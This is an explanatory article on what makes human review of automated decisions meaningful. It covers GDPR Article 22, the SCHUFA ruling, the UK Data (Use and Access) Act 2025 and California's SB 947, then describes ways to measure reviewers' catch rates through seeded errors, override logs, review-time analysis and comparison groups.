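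Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

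Read literally, the article stops applying once any person takes part. Green says this gives organisations an incentive to add superficial human approval. European regulators tried to close this gap with guidance that requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that lenders refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, in the court's view, companies could avoid Article 22 by separating the scoring from the final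 decision.

The SCHUFA test is about how much the score determines the outcome, not how good the bank employee's review is. A bank whose staff study every application carefully but almost always follow the score might struggle to show that its decisions don't draw strongly on the score. Records of when and why staff depart from it would be useful evidence.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person from their data. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

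A rubber stamp should therefore fail the test, but the law doesn't require a person to take part in every important decision. An organisation can generally fully automate such a decision if it informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" by results, so a reviewer with real authority and enough time could probably satisfy it while missing most errors.

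California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output for that decision. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies".

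The reviewer may corroborate the output using the data that produced it or other sources, such as personnel files and witness interviews. Allwork.Space describes an earlier version of the law that would have required the reviewer to investigate independently. Suppose a system recommends dismissing an employee because a faulty badge reader recorded ten absences. A reviewer who checks the badge records will confirm the absences, while one who asks the supervisor will discover the mistake. Both seem to meet the wording of the law, so it requires more than a reviewer's presence but doesn't ensure an effective review.

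The law gives employers a reason to keep evidence. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that an employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. The employee gets a written notice, a person to contact and, on request, a description of her own data, but the law gives her no right to a hearing.

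### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many the reviewer finds. Anthropic did this when it inserted dangerous commands into its coding agent's permission prompts. An organisation can do the same in its daily work:

1. Collect realistic errors, preferably ones that the AI has made before.
2. Add them to the reviewer's ordinary queue at unpredictable times, with nothing to mark them as tests.
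3. Block them from taking effect, even if the reviewer approves them.
4. Record the reviewer's answer, then tell her that the case was a test.

Waiting for natural errors would take too long. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A representative sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would cut the measured catch rate from 100% to 50%.

Airports have long used this method for baggage screening. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial, so that nobody searches the bag for an object that isn't there. Security managers use the results to measure detection and train staff.

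Suppose the utility seeds 30 errors over three months and the operator catches 21, or 70%. Her true catch rate could be quite different, because 30 is a small number. The 95% interval contains every rate *p* for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of *p*:

|0.70 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30)

Solving for *p* gives limits of about 52% and 83%. With four times as many seeded errors (120, with 84 caught), the interval would be about half as wide, from 61% to 77%. If the operator caught only 15 of the next 30, the fall from 70% to 50% could still be due to chance (p-value 0.11).

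The utility should also count how often she overturns outputs that it knows to be correct. If she overturns 5% of them, the interval of 52% to 83% for the share of errors she catches means that her reviews reduce the total number of errors only when the AI's error rate is above a threshold between 5.7% and 8.8%. That range may be narrow enough for the utility to decide which alarms she should review.

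Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people find rare targets harder to spot than common ones. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the utility seeds errors much more often than real ones occur, the measured catch rate will probably be too high. But regular practice may keep reviewers alert. Stein reports that training reduces pilots' over-reliance on automation more when it exposes them to deliberate automation failures than when it only warns them.

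Seeded tests have another limit when a check depends on operational context. The utility can swap two transformers' temperature records and see whether the operator notices the mismatch on her screen. But if she would normally find the error by phoning the substation, the person who answers must be part of the test. Otherwise that person will tell her everything is normal, and she may wrongly conclude that the seeded record is correct.

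The utility should also test whether a rejection has any effect. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection and still leave the software able to act. Engineers can have someone reject a harmless order, such as a change in fan speed, and check whether the software carries it out anyway.

Asking reviewers how they would behave is no substitute for these tests. Stein describes flight simulations in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they wouldn't.

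### Override logs

Seeded errors test whether a reviewer catches planted mistakes. A log of her real overrides shows how she responds to facts that arise in actual work. Each entry should include the AI outputs, her judgment before she saw them, her reason for the override, the fact it relies on, how she confirmed that fact, and the eventual outcome. The entry needs a confirmed fact because an auditor can't check an impression later.

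As with the bail decisions, the log often lacks the outcome of the option not taken.

| Software's choice (invented example) | Operator's override | What the utility can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Take the transformer out | Leave it in service | Whether it fails |
| Leave it in service | Take the transformer out | Nothing, unless someone inspects it |

An operator who orders too many outages will therefore have a log with no visible mistakes. Suppose she made 40 overrides last year. In 25 of them she cancelled an outage, and 3 of those transformers then failed. The failures cost 12 units and the outages would have cost 25, so these overrides saved 13 units. In the other 15 she ordered an outage, at a total cost of 15 units. That money was wasted if none of those transformers would have failed, but it prevented losses of 60 units if all of them would have. Overall, her overrides could have cost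 the utility as much as 2 units or saved it as much as 58.

Inspections can narrow that range. If engineers find that 5 of the 15 transformers would have failed, the outages saved 5 units and her overrides saved 18 in total. Where inspection is impossible, the utility could choose at random between her decision and the software's in some close cases and record the results. At a 27% chance of failure, leaving a transformer in service has an expected cost of 1.08 units, compared with 1 for an outage, so the two choices differ by only 0.08 units. It would be wrong to choose at random where a mistake could injure someone, or where the operator has confirmed a fact that clearly settles the case.

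The log also leaves out the AI errors that she accepted. Auditors have to look for those in a random sample of the cases she approved.

### Review time and comparison groups

Average review time is weak evidence that review works, because a reviewer can spend two minutes on every case and still give the hard ones too little attention. The utility should compare review time with the difficulty of each alarm, which it might rank by how close the combined estimate is to 25%, whether the two systems conflict and whether a crew has recently worked on the transformer. If the operator spends about as long on the hardest alarms as on the easiest, she probably isn't adjusting her effort to their difficulty.

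Review time is only indirect evidence, since an expert may settle a hard case quickly and a slow reviewer may just have been interrupted. It helps to also record the minimum time needed to read the evidence. If the temperature history takes at least 90 seconds to open and read, a reviewer who approved in ten seconds can't have read it. It also helps to record which files the reviewer opened, which is one way to measure what Stein calls verification depth.

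To measure what the reviewer contributes, the organisation needs to compare three arrangements on the same kind of case: the AI alone, the person alone, and the person with the AI. The AI's answers are already on record, and the organisation can randomly choose which cases a person judges with the AI's output and which without it. The difference in results between the person with the AI and the AI alone is what the person adds. The difference between the person with the AI and the person alone is what the AI adds, so anyone who reports only that comparison could credit human review with a gain that came from the software.

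The test cases should include AI errors in a realistic proportion. Stein cites a study of American clinicians in which accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. A test using only accurate outputs would have missed the larger effect.

A reviewer's results can differ from the AI's only in the cases where she changed its answer. Suppose she reviews 500 cases and changes 40 answers, correcting 26 errors and introducing 14. Her changes add a net 12 correct answers, raising accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. But if each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. If she changed 80 answers in 1,000 cases with the same success rate, that probability would fall to about 1%.

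### Warning signs and responses

A reviewer who approves 99.8% of outputs may be doing her job well if the AI is almost always right. The organisation should first audit a random sample to estimate the AI's error rate. Her catch rate can't be higher than her rejection rate divided by that error rate. If 3% of outputs are wrong and she rejects 0.2%, she catches at most one error in 15, even if every rejection is correct. In that case the organisation should send her fewer cases, with more time and evidence for each, and stop counting her approval as a safeguard until tests with seeded errors show that she catches more. If the audit instead finds that the AI is almost always right, sampled audits can replace most of the approvals.

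Stein suggests that a falling rate of changed outputs, or of inserted errors caught, may be an early sign of over-reliance. But reviewers also change fewer outputs when the AI improves, so the organisation should check both rates. A better AI doesn't make the inserted errors harder to find, so if the reviewer starts to miss those as well, she is probably checking less.

If an operator's review time doesn't vary from alarm to alarm, the utility should first examine her workload. If a quota leaves her two minutes for every alarm, retraining her won't help, and the utility should drop the quota or route the easy alarms elsewhere. If she has enough time but doesn't use it, the software could ask her, on a sample of hard cases, to record her own judgment and the evidence for it before showing her the AI's output.

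An operator's overrides may be no better than chance, and the chance rate depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, random overrides would be right 10% of the time, and an operator who does no better can't tell which outputs are wrong. An operator whose overrides are right 40% of the time has some skill, but her overrides still lower accuracy, because more than half of them must be right to improve it.

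The utility should start its response by looking at the reasons in the log. If overrides based on a confirmed fact do well and those based on an impression do badly, it should keep allowing the first kind and require a second opinion for the other. If neither kind does well, it can stop operators from overriding in that category of case but still let them report facts for the software to use. Once there are enough cases, it should look at each person's record separately, because a minority of judges in the bail research made useful overrides.
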